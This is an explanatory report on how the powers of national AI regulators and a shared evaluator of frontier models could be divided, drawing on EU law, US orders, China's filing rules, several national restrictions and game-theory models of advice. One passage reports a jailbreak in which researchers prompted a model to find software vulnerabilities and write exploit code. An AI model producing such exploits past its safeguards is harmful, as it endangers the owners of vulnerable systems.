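# Binding and advisory powers of national AI regulators and a central evaluator

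## Regulators, evaluators and the kinds of legal power

National AI regulators are public authorities with legal power over artificial intelligence in one country, or in one state of a federation such as the United States. A central evaluator is a body that tests AI models on behalf of several such jurisdictions, whether or not its findings are binding. The question of how to divide powers between them arises mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because developers often offer the same model in many countries within days.

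Regulators in different countries may each want to know what the same model can do. Testing is slow and costly, few people do it well, and it often depends on access that only the developer can give, so there is a good case for testing once and sharing the results. But a regulator may reject the results, or accept them and still reach a different conclusion from another country's regulator. The disagreement then remains unless someone has the authority to settle it.

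Governments have already set up central bodies for medicines, aircraft, banks and personal data, and have given them very different powers. Some only advise, while others mediate between national authorities, bind them once a defined condition is met, or take the final decision themselves. Comparing these bodies with those that now deal with AI requires distinguishing between several things covered by words like "oversight" and "approval".

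### Measuring, judging, permitting

When a government "vets" a model, it may be measuring it, judging it, or permitting or forbidding it. Measuring means finding out what the model does, such as how many of a set of hacking tasks it completes. Judging means deciding whether a model with that ability poses an acceptable risk. Permitting or forbidding means legally allowing the model onto a market or barring it. One office can do all three, or different offices can do them.

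The Associated Press drew a comparison with cars in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The US road safety agency measures and judges cars by crashing them into walls with dummies inside, analysing and publishing the data, and setting national safety standards. It does not license each new car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and the agency can order a recall if they do not.

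The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is a group of government testing bodies. Its *Best Practice* (2026) sets out the steps for one common kind of test, in which software grades an AI model's answers. According to the document, evaluators should first decide why they are testing, then define the exact ability they want to measure and choose a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) that captures it. Next, they write a protocol for wording the prompts, querying the model and scoring its output. They should also use "capability elicitation", which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do, because its default behaviour may not reveal abilities that a determined user would find. The network left the interpretation of results out of the document's scope, so evaluators who follow every step will have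 a well-documented score but no official view on whether it is too high.

Measuring and judging overlap somewhat. Two competent teams can report different scores for one model because one of them tried harder to elicit its capabilities. A test's purpose also shapes its design. NAAIMES gives the example of a hiring tool, where one employer cares most about missing strong candidates and another about letting weak ones through, so each needs a different measure of success. The distinction still matters a good deal for what a central evaluator can achieve, because regulators who disagree about a score can rerun the test together, but further testing won't settle a disagreement about how much risk their citizens should bear.

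US policy in 2026 shows that a government can measure and judge AI models without requiring permission for their release. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under section 3, several departments jointly develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This is a narrow judgement, because it identifies models that deserve attention without declaring any of them unsafe. Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The section expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance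 or permits, so the order does not stop a developer from releasing a model that crosses the threshold.

Britain began with a similar separation between testing and regulation. When the UK government set up its testing institute in 2023, it said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that it would first work to understand the capabilities and risks of advanced models, and that this understanding would then inform its regulatory framework.

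### Binding and advisory

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the two treaties on which the EU rests, contains about as clear a statement of the difference as exists anywhere. In the consolidated text that the European Union (2012) published in its Official Journal, the article lists five kinds of legal act:

- A regulation applies generally, binds in its entirety and takes direct effect in every member state. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is a regulation.
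- A directive binds member states as to the result but leaves them the choice of form and methods.
- A decision binds in its entirety and, if it names its addressees, binds only them.
- Recommendations and opinions, the remaining two, "shall have no binding force".

Terms vary outside the EU, but the same test works. The addressee of a binding decision must carry it out unless a court sets it aside, while the addressee of an advisory opinion may lawfully reject it. A respected adviser's opinion is still advisory even if ministers always follow it, because they could refuse it without breaking the law.

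The name of a legal instrument is a poor guide to whether it is binding. The legal scholar Karl Riesenhuber explains in *Legal Instruments of the EU (Others)* that EU lawyers classify an act by its content, not its formal name, and that the classification determines both its effect and how it can be challenged. A bill now before the US Congress shows why this matters. Under the American AI Security Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on November 10, 2026, the NSA would review powerful models before release and make "recommendations" to their developers. But MeriTalk reports in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that developers would generally have to implement these recommendations before deploying their models. Where that condition applies, the recommendations would be binding in practice.

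### Four questions that locate a power

"Binding" and "advisory" are too coarse to describe most real bodies. Four questions do better:

1. Whom does the body address: the developer, a regulator, a government, the public?
2. What happens if the addressee ignores it?
3. What happens if the body stays silent?
4. Which court, if any, can review what it did?

The effect of a binding finding depends on whom it binds. Suppose a central evaluator finds a model too dangerous to offer, and this finding binds the regulators of ten countries. Each regulator must still issue its own order to the developer under national law, and the developer can contest each order in that country's courts. If the evaluator could bind the developer directly, a single decision would close all ten markets. Both arrangements are binding, but in the first a reluctant regulator can delay issuing its order.

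Ignoring the body can lead to a fine, a forced withdrawal of the product, a required public explanation or no penalty at all. The public explanation is required under "comply or explain", an arrangement between binding and advisory power in which the addressee must either follow a recommendation or state openly why it will not. Ignoring a voluntary standard could also have legal consequences later, even if it carries no direct penalty. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on controls and audits for frontier models. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), points out that such commitments can, over time, shape expectations of reasonable conduct, including for companies that never signed. If judges come to share those expectations, a company that ignored a voluntary standard could have to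 pay damages in a negligence suit.

A law that requires a product to be cleared must specify what happens if the reviewer misses its deadline. Under the American AI Security Act, the government would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30 more, and the developer could deploy if the evaluation wasn't finished in time. If a missed deadline instead counted as refusal, a reviewer could block a model by doing nothing, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a larger reviewing staff. When a missed deadline counts as approval, the reviewer's legal power depends in practice on its budget, because it cannot block a model if it lacks the staff to finish the review in time. When a purely advisory body issues no findings, no one's rights change, but findings are all it has to offer. The Associated Press reports that the American government's AI testing center has stopped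 publishing its findings, and that Congress began asking why in August 2026.

Courts mostly review acts that change someone's legal position. In the EU, Article 263 of the same treaty lets the Court of Justice review the acts of EU agencies if they are meant to have legal effects on third parties, and it excludes the recommendations and opinions of the main institutions. In 2018 the Court rejected Belgium's challenge to a recommendation on online gambling by the European Commission, the EU's executive, because the recommendation was not binding. A company can therefore challenge a formal ban in court, but if it loses customers over a damning advisory report, it may find that no judge will review the report. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, under section 5(c), so a developer who thought that the NSA had misclassified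 its model would have to sue under some other law.

### One legal order or many

The answers depend heavily on whether the disagreeing regulators share a legal order with common courts above them. Regulators in EU member states do, as do those in the states of a federation. Other regulators belong to sovereign states with no common authority above them.

A shared legal order does not prevent disputes over who regulates AI, but it provides a way to settle them. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury reported that New York and California were passing laws on frontier models while a bipartisan draft in Congress would have temporarily displaced certain state AI laws. The Department of Justice had also joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Valid federal law overrides state law under the US Constitution, and Colorado would have to comply with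 a Supreme Court ruling on the matter. In the EU, the Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice, which can fine a government that ignores its judgment.

Between sovereign states there is no such end point unless they have agreed to one. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. A central evaluator that serves several sovereign states therefore starts out as an adviser, and can become more than that only through a treaty, or because individual countries choose to write its findings into their own law. (EU members once stood in this position towards one another, and treaties took them out of it.)

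Sovereign states can bind companies. The EU can order an American developer to take a model off the European market, and the developer will probably obey if it wants to keep selling there, but the EU cannot order the US government to do the same in America. The national testing bodies are not neutral about such conflicts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses the American center, lists among the center's tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" (*Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). In a notice about the international network of testing bodies, NIST (2026) also said that the center would continue to advocate for US interests there. The center can still test models honestly, but this mandate gives foreign regulators some reason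 to want a second test.

### Who does what to a model

The EU AI Office is one of four bodies that come up often in discussions of frontier AI. It is part of the European Commission and carries out the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

The American center is better known by its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, as federal agencies began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on the president's orders. It tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. NIST says companies work with it "on a voluntary basis". The center does not need a developer's agreement to test models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, and it has assessed one such Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

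Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with the job of informing governments.

The members of NAAIMES, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. France takes part both directly and through the EU.

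| Body | What it may do to a model |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand information, test the model and, through the Commission's powers, make its provider restrict or withdraw it in the EU |
| CAISI (now CAISSI), United States | Test it, by agreement with the developer or from public weights, and report; it cannot block release |
| AISI, United Kingdom | Test it, with the developer's cooperation where the model is not public, and inform governments; it cannot block release |
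| NAAIMES, international | Nothing in its own right; members develop shared testing methods and carry out joint tests |

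## What counts as an inconsistent approval of a frontier model

In most countries, no office formally approves a frontier model before its release, so a developer launches the model and waits to see whether any authority objects. "Approval" here therefore means any official act, or deliberate failure to act, that lets a developer offer a model in a jurisdiction. Approvals are inconsistent when the same model has different official outcomes in different jurisdictions at the same time.

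### What takes the place of approval

An official clearance comes closest to approval in the ordinary sense. On June 30, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that his department had worked with the AI company Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", one of its Claude models (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). He was announcing the end of a restriction his department had imposed 18 days earlier.

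An order to suspend, by contrast, applies to a model that is already available. A government can also ask a developer to restrict a model without ordering it to. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but, according to Gold, objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

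Regulators most often say nothing about a model, and this is the hardest outcome to interpret. A regulator that investigates a model and takes no action has in a sense made a decision, but silence from a regulator with no staff or no power over AI is not evidence of approval or disapproval. Counting that silence as approval would turn nearly every restriction in any country into an international dispute.

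A model's absence from a market does not show that a regulator refused it. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) reports a study finding that 11% of advanced language-model releases were delayed or blocked in Europe compared with the United States. A developer that holds back a launch because it fears a rule has received no official decision, so counting missing models as refusals will overstate how often regulators disagree.

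### China's filing rules

China comes much closer to formal approval before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A provider must complete a security assessment and a filing if its service has "public-opinion attributes or social-mobilization capability" (the translation in AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*). That covers services that could shape opinion or help people organise, which includes most public chatbots.

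A company that develops, fine-tunes or independently deploys a model makes a full filing. A company whose application uses a model someone else has already filed only needs to register the application. Providers apply through their local cyberspace authority, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains, and the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), announces the results. By the end of 2025, 748 services had been filed and 435 applications registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). AppInChina puts the totals at 988 and 598 as of June 30, 2026.

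A filing is formally a record that the provider lodges, but in practice it looks much like a licence that an official grants. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, which is longer than simply recording a document would take (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). The CAC may take down public services that have not filed, and app stores must check compliance before they list a service, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

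The rules are still expanding. Under measures that took effect in July 2026, providers of services that imitate human companions must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins. Enforcement has also broadened. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly AI bulletin, reports that the first phase of a CAC clean-up campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, and that planners are speeding up work on a general AI law.

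A Chinese filing is hard to compare with a decision elsewhere for two reasons. It covers a service, so two companies that deploy the same open model must each file. It also mostly concerns content, so a model could pass the required test and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 called for providers to sample at least 1,000 test prompts and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The committee's list of 31 risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values" and also includes discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights.

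### Five causes of disagreement

When two regulators reach different outcomes on one model, the cause is usually one or more of the following:

1. Different evidence. One regulator has a test result or an incident report that the other has not seen. If they share it, the disagreement should end.
2. Different risk thresholds. Both accept the same evidence, but one will tolerate more risk than the other, or wants more proof before it acts.
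3. Different legal tests. The law tells one regulator to ask about personal data and the other to ask about national security. Both may be right, because they are answering different questions.
4. Different model versions or dates. The developer has changed the safeguards between the two decisions, or one regulator has decided while the other is still investigating.
5. National interest. A government protects its own citizens, companies or military advantage, and gives less weight to the effects elsewhere.

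Asking what would have to change for the regulators to agree helps identify the cause in a particular case. A central evaluator can help most with the first and fourth causes, because it can supply evidence and record exactly which version it tested.

### Italy, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to their data being used for training, and an age check.

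The other EU authorities apply the same law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to the same product, but none of them followed Italy in banning ChatGPT. Spain's authority opened an investigation in April, the French one was looking into complaints, and the European authorities jointly set up a task force. Much of what worried Italy's Garante was public, including OpenAI's privacy notice and a data leak ten days before the order. So differences in evidence, legal test or product version don't explain why only Italy imposed a ban, and no obvious national interest was at stake. The remaining explanation is that the authorities had different thresholds for acting. The Garante thought the likely breach was serious enough for an emergency order, while its counterparts preferred to finish their inquiries first. The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU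 at the time, so no single authority had the lead.

Italy's restriction of DeepSeek looks similar at first. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On January 28 the Garante asked what data the company collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. Two DeepSeek companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found their reply wholly inadequate and on January 30 ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

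Irish and French regulators had also questioned DeepSeek, but most EU authorities imposed no restriction. The threshold may again explain part of this, but the Garante also had new evidence, because the companies had replied to it denying that they owed any duties under European law. Timing also mattered. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring German users' data to China, and reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. A comparison made in February would have shown Italy and Berlin disagreeing, but five months later they were fairly close.

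In both cases the regulators were asking about the handling of personal data, not how capable or dangerous the model was. A central evaluator with excellent tests for hacking or weapons knowledge would have had almost nothing to contribute. The EU has a separate procedure for disputes between its data protection authorities. The DeepSeek order also did not restrict the model itself. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, so anyone in Italy could lawfully download them and run the model without sending data to China.

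### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government decision made two models unavailable in every country. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

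The order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Commerce relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China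 and Russia.

The second provision fits the order badly, because it concerns named countries and the order covered all foreigners. A more basic problem is that someone who uses a model over the internet may not receive an export at all, since they send a prompt and get an answer but never see the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown notes that BIS treated remote access to software as outside its controls in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, and a bill in Congress would give BIS the authority it now seemed to assume it already had.

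Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority.

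The evidence Anthropic saw was thin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The source turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders can repeat this kind of test.

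A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that CAISI, the government's testing centre, was responsible for assessing models, and that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, did not need sign-off from other departments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the two sides disagreed less about how well the safeguards worked than about how much remaining risk to accept. Critics objected that outsiders could not tell how much risk was acceptable. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that a formal licensing regime would at least have required public reasons and a chance to appeal.

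Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, but its letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). For four days, some American organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5, the version with more, remained unavailable to everyone. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. DW lists several conditions from Lutnick's letter, including a promise to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic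 also offered the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and computing power for testing them.

All five causes show up here to some degree, but national interest comes first. The order restricted access by nationality rather than intended use, based on what foreigners might gain at America's expense. The legal test followed from that, since the interests of a Toronto hospital that used Fable 5 to write software don't count under export law. Evidence and threshold come next. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and no other government is known to have ordered the model's withdrawal. Versions matter too, because the Fable 5 that returned in July had different safeguards from the one Commerce had restricted, so a foreign regulator's results from early June would no longer have applied to it.

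The approvals were inconsistent by the definition at the start of this section, because the United States restricted the model and other countries said nothing. Users did not see the inconsistency, because the model became unavailable everywhere. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary pathway in the president's executive order on AI. That probably gives future White House requests, like the one to OpenAI, more weight than their legal form suggests.

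### Disagreement by chance

Regulators can also disagree solely because of error. Suppose five regulators apply the same standard to the same version of an unsafe model. Each runs its own tests and has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five correctly refuse it is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. In the other 22.6% of cases, at least one regulator clears it. All five clear it only about once in 3.2 million cases, so nearly all of those cases are split decisions.

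Regulators disagree more often over safe models than over unsafe ones. If each of five regulators independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe model, all five approve it in only 59% of cases, and they disagree in nearly all of the other 41%.

How much harm this does depends on the rule that turns five decisions into one result:

| Rule for worldwide release | An unsafe model gets out | A safe model is blocked |
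|---|---|---|
| One clearance is enough | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| A majority must clear it | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| All five must clear it | 0.00003% | 41% |

Nobody has adopted any of these rules for AI, but they can still take effect in practice. If one country lets a developer publish a model's weights, people everywhere can download them, so a single clearance makes the model available worldwide. A single refusal stops the model for everyone if the developer cannot separate the users an order covers from the rest, as happened with Fable 5.

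Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the first of these problems in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016). They consider a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous scientific discovery. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the step would do good. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the group, and that member is the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits. The problem gets worse as the group grows. With ten regulators instead of five, the unsafe model above would be released 40% of the time. The paper also describes the reverse case, in which any member can spoil a step that needs everyone's cooperation, so the group acts too rarely. It proposes that members give up some independence, for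 example by deferring to a majority or to a shared procedure, even when they feel sure of their own view.

The arithmetic partly supports that advice. On the assumptions above, four clearances and one refusal are about 11,000 times more likely when the model is safe than when it is unsafe, so a regulator that refuses alone should doubt its decision. But this doesn't show that Italy was wrong about ChatGPT, because the other authorities had not examined the service and found it lawful. Most had not decided anything, which doesn't count as clearance. The argument also assumes that all regulators apply the same standard, so it doesn't account for disagreements over thresholds, legal tests or national interest.

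The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation, because regulators rarely start from separate evidence. They read the same safety report from the developer, test through access that the developer provides, and often use the same public benchmarks. If the developer failed to draw out a dangerous ability, and all five regulators choose the same tests because of its report, they may all miss it too.

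Suppose that in 4% of unsafe cases the shared evidence shows so little sign of the danger that every regulator clears the model, and that separate mistakes bring each regulator's total error rate to 5%, the same as before. The regulators now disagree in only 4.9% of unsafe cases instead of 22.6%, but a majority approves the unsafe model 4% of the time, about 35 times as often as before. Requiring all five to approve does no better. If the regulators all adopt a single test result, they never disagree, and they approve an unsafe model 5% of the time under either rule.

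## Advisory opinions that national regulators may reject

A national regulator may reject a shared test result that it receives as an advisory opinion, but the law can still require the regulator to ask for the opinion, wait for it, or give reasons for departing from it. Courts can enforce these duties. In 1980 the European Court of Justice annulled a regulation on isoglucose, a sweetener, because the Council of Ministers had adopted it without waiting for the European Parliament's opinion, even though the Council was free to reject that opinion.

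### The case for advice

Wrongly allowing a powerful model onto the market, or wrongly keeping it off, can do a great deal of harm. Voters can remove a government that makes the wrong decision, but they can't remove an international panel of testers. If the evaluator only advises, the decision stays with people who are accountable for it in their own country.

A government can also take advice from anyone without amending a treaty or a statute, and can stop listening if the adviser turns out to be poor. An advisory body may cost less than a licensing body too, as Europe's experience with medicines suggests. By 1980 a European committee was giving non-binding opinions on new drugs, and consumer groups wanted a licensing body instead. The European Commission's *Report on the Approximation of the Laws Relating to Proprietary Medicinal Products* (1980) called that idea tempting in principle but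 prohibitively expensive. A new body would have needed its own scientists, a large staff and perhaps laboratories, while the national agencies continued to operate alongside it indefinitely.

Neither argument would matter much if regulators ignored the advice. The case for an advisory evaluator therefore also depends on the claim that a body without legal power can still get others to follow its advice if it knows more than they do.

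### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) is economists' standard account of how this happens. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but usually won't if the subordinate is much better informed and wants roughly the same things.

In their model, a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates. Some are bad enough that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. By spending effort, the principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. If the principal learns this, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent does, she accepts the agent's proposal, because picking any other project would be a guess. The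 agent's proposal is therefore accepted with probability (1 − E) × e.

With an advisory evaluator, the regulator is the principal and the evaluator is the agent. Suppose that in 20% of cases a small regulator can work out what a new model does, and that the evaluator can do so in 90%. The evaluator's recommendation then settles the 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) in which only the evaluator can work this out, even though it has no legal power. If the regulator hires a testing team and raises its own rate to 70%, the evaluator's share drops to 27%.

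Aghion and Tirole find that real authority shifts towards an agent when the principal is overloaded or a decision is urgent. Regulators of frontier models are likely to face both conditions, since developers launch in many countries within days. Sharing an adviser has a similar effect, because each regulator gets only part of the benefit of checking the adviser's work and so has less reason to check it.

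All this helps the evaluator, but it weakens the argument from accountability. A minister who approves whatever the evaluator recommends will answer to voters for someone else's judgement. The minister can still refuse in an extreme case, which preserves some accountability, but less than the formal power to reject advice suggests.

The right to overrule also has drawbacks. In the model, the more often the principal finds things out for herself, the less effort the agent makes, because his findings matter less often. If their interests differ enough, the agent will also withhold information that would make the principal's own investigation easier. An evaluator in that position might send regulators its verdict but withhold the test transcripts. Giving the agent the formal right to decide removes both problems, but the principal loses control.

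### What gets lost between adviser and regulator

An evaluator may be stricter or more lenient than the regulator it advises, and the regulator will allow for that when it reads the advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that, in this situation, a better-informed adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

A simple version shows why. A model's risk is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The regulator knows this range, but only the evaluator knows the exact figure. The regulator chooses how strictly to treat the model, on the same scale, and wants strictness to equal risk. The evaluator wants strictness to equal risk plus b, and both sides know b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the strictness chosen and the strictness it wanted. Economists call the evaluator's report "cheap talk" because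 the regulator cannot check it and it affects losses only through the strictness the regulator chooses.

If b = 0.1 and the regulator believed exact figures, an evaluator that saw a risk of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the strictness it prefers. The regulator would expect this and subtract 0.1, the evaluator would then add a little more, and the regulator could no longer learn the risk from exact figures.

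A cruder report remains credible because exaggerating it would make the regulator much stricter than the evaluator wants. Suppose the evaluator can report only "low", for risks below 0.3, or "high". The regulator responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An evaluator that sees a risk of 0.2 wants strictness of 0.3. "Low" would fall short of that by 0.15 and "high" would overshoot it by 0.35, so the evaluator truthfully reports "low". The dividing line is at 0.3 because an evaluator that sees that risk wants strictness of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses.

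With b = 0.3, even an answer of "low" or "high" tells the regulator nothing. An evaluator that sees no risk still wants strictness of 0.3. If the two sides define "low" very narrowly, that answer leads to strictness near 0, while "high" leads to at least 0.5, which is closer to what the evaluator wants. The evaluator therefore says "high" whatever it finds, and the regulator ignores the answer and sets strictness at 0.5.

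The formulas in Jain and Roy (2026), *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the regulator's expected loss under each arrangement:

| Gap b | Regulator decides with no advice | Regulator decides after advice | Evaluator decides | Evaluator decides, up to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

When the evaluator decides, strictness always differs from the regulator's ideal by b, so the regulator loses b². At b = 0.1, this loss is about a third of the loss under advice. At b = 0.3, it is slightly larger than the loss with no adviser.

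*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found the same pattern more generally. A principal does better to hand the decision to an adviser than to take the adviser's advice, unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. The paper also found that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme.

The worked example makes a weaker case for advisory power than the table suggests. Advice carries information only while b is below 0.25, and throughout that range the regulator would do better to let the evaluator decide. Delegation remains better until b reaches about 0.29. Above that, the regulator should keep the decision, but the evaluator's advice is uninformative. On these assumptions, advice is never both informative and the better arrangement, so anyone who defends advisory power must rely on accountability or show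 that the assumptions are wrong.

In the compromise shown in the last column of the table, the regulator commits in advance to accept any strictness up to 1 − b, or 0.7 when b = 0.3. The evaluator gets the strictness it prefers on lower-risk models and is limited to that maximum on the rest. A law would do something similar if it let an evaluator impose safeguards on a model but left the decision to ban it to the regulator.

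A central evaluator would also advise several regulators at once. Suppose it is 0.1 stricter than one regulator and 0.3 stricter than another, cares equally about both outcomes, and must publish one report for both. Exaggerating to move the more lenient regulator would push the other too far, so the evaluator behaves as if it were 0.2 stricter than each. Both regulators then lose about 0.061. The more lenient one benefits from the shared report because it would have learned nothing from private advice, while the stricter one could have lost only 0.031 if advised alone. Their decisions still always differ by 0.2 because they draw the same conclusion about the risk but prefer different responses to it.

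### How far the example carries

The figures assume that risk is uniformly distributed, that losses are squared, and that the evaluator knows the exact risk without effort. They also assume that the two sides settle on the most informative way of communicating. Wolitzky points out in his lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2024), that an uninformative outcome, which economists call "babbling", is always possible too. If regulators expect empty reports, they will ignore them, and the evaluator then has no reason to write better ones. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) notes that neither side can escape this situation alone, whereas delegation has only one outcome in its model.

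Other assumptions in the worked example favour delegation too much. It takes the evaluator's knowledge as given, but real evaluators choose which tests to run. An expert who will make the decision gathers whatever information serves their own preferences. Deimen and Szalay show in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* that an expert who has to persuade someone else may gather information that is equally useful to both of them, and that in such cases advice works better than delegation.

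The regulator may also face a yes-or-no decision instead of choosing a point on a scale. *Accept or Reject* studies this case and finds that, when the decision-maker has no information of its own, informative advice leads to the same result as delegation. Suppose the regulator wants to suspend any model with a risk above 0.5, the evaluator would suspend any above 0.2, and mistakes are worse for the regulator the further the risk is from 0.5. When the evaluator recommends suspension, the regulator can infer only that the risk is between 0.2 and 1, with an average of 0.6, so it does best to agree. The same gap of 0.3 made advice useless on the sliding scale, but here the regulator always follows the evaluator's recommendation. It therefore suspends the 30% of models with risks between 0.2 and 0.5, which it would prefer not to suspend, and it could avoid this only by finding out more for itself.

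### When regulators can check the findings

The strongest reason to doubt the worked example is that a test result is more than a bare claim. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik divides most theoretical work on direct communication into cheap talk and work where information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but cannot lie about it.

If the evaluator can prove what it found, its bias no longer matters. Suppose it wants the regulator to be strict. It will certainly show a very high risk score, so if it shows nothing, the regulator infers that the score was not very high. An evaluator with a fairly high score will then prefer to show it rather than let the regulator assume something lower, and the same reasoning applies to each lower score in turn. In the end, only an evaluator with the lowest score would withhold it, and the regulator can infer that score from the evaluator's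 silence.

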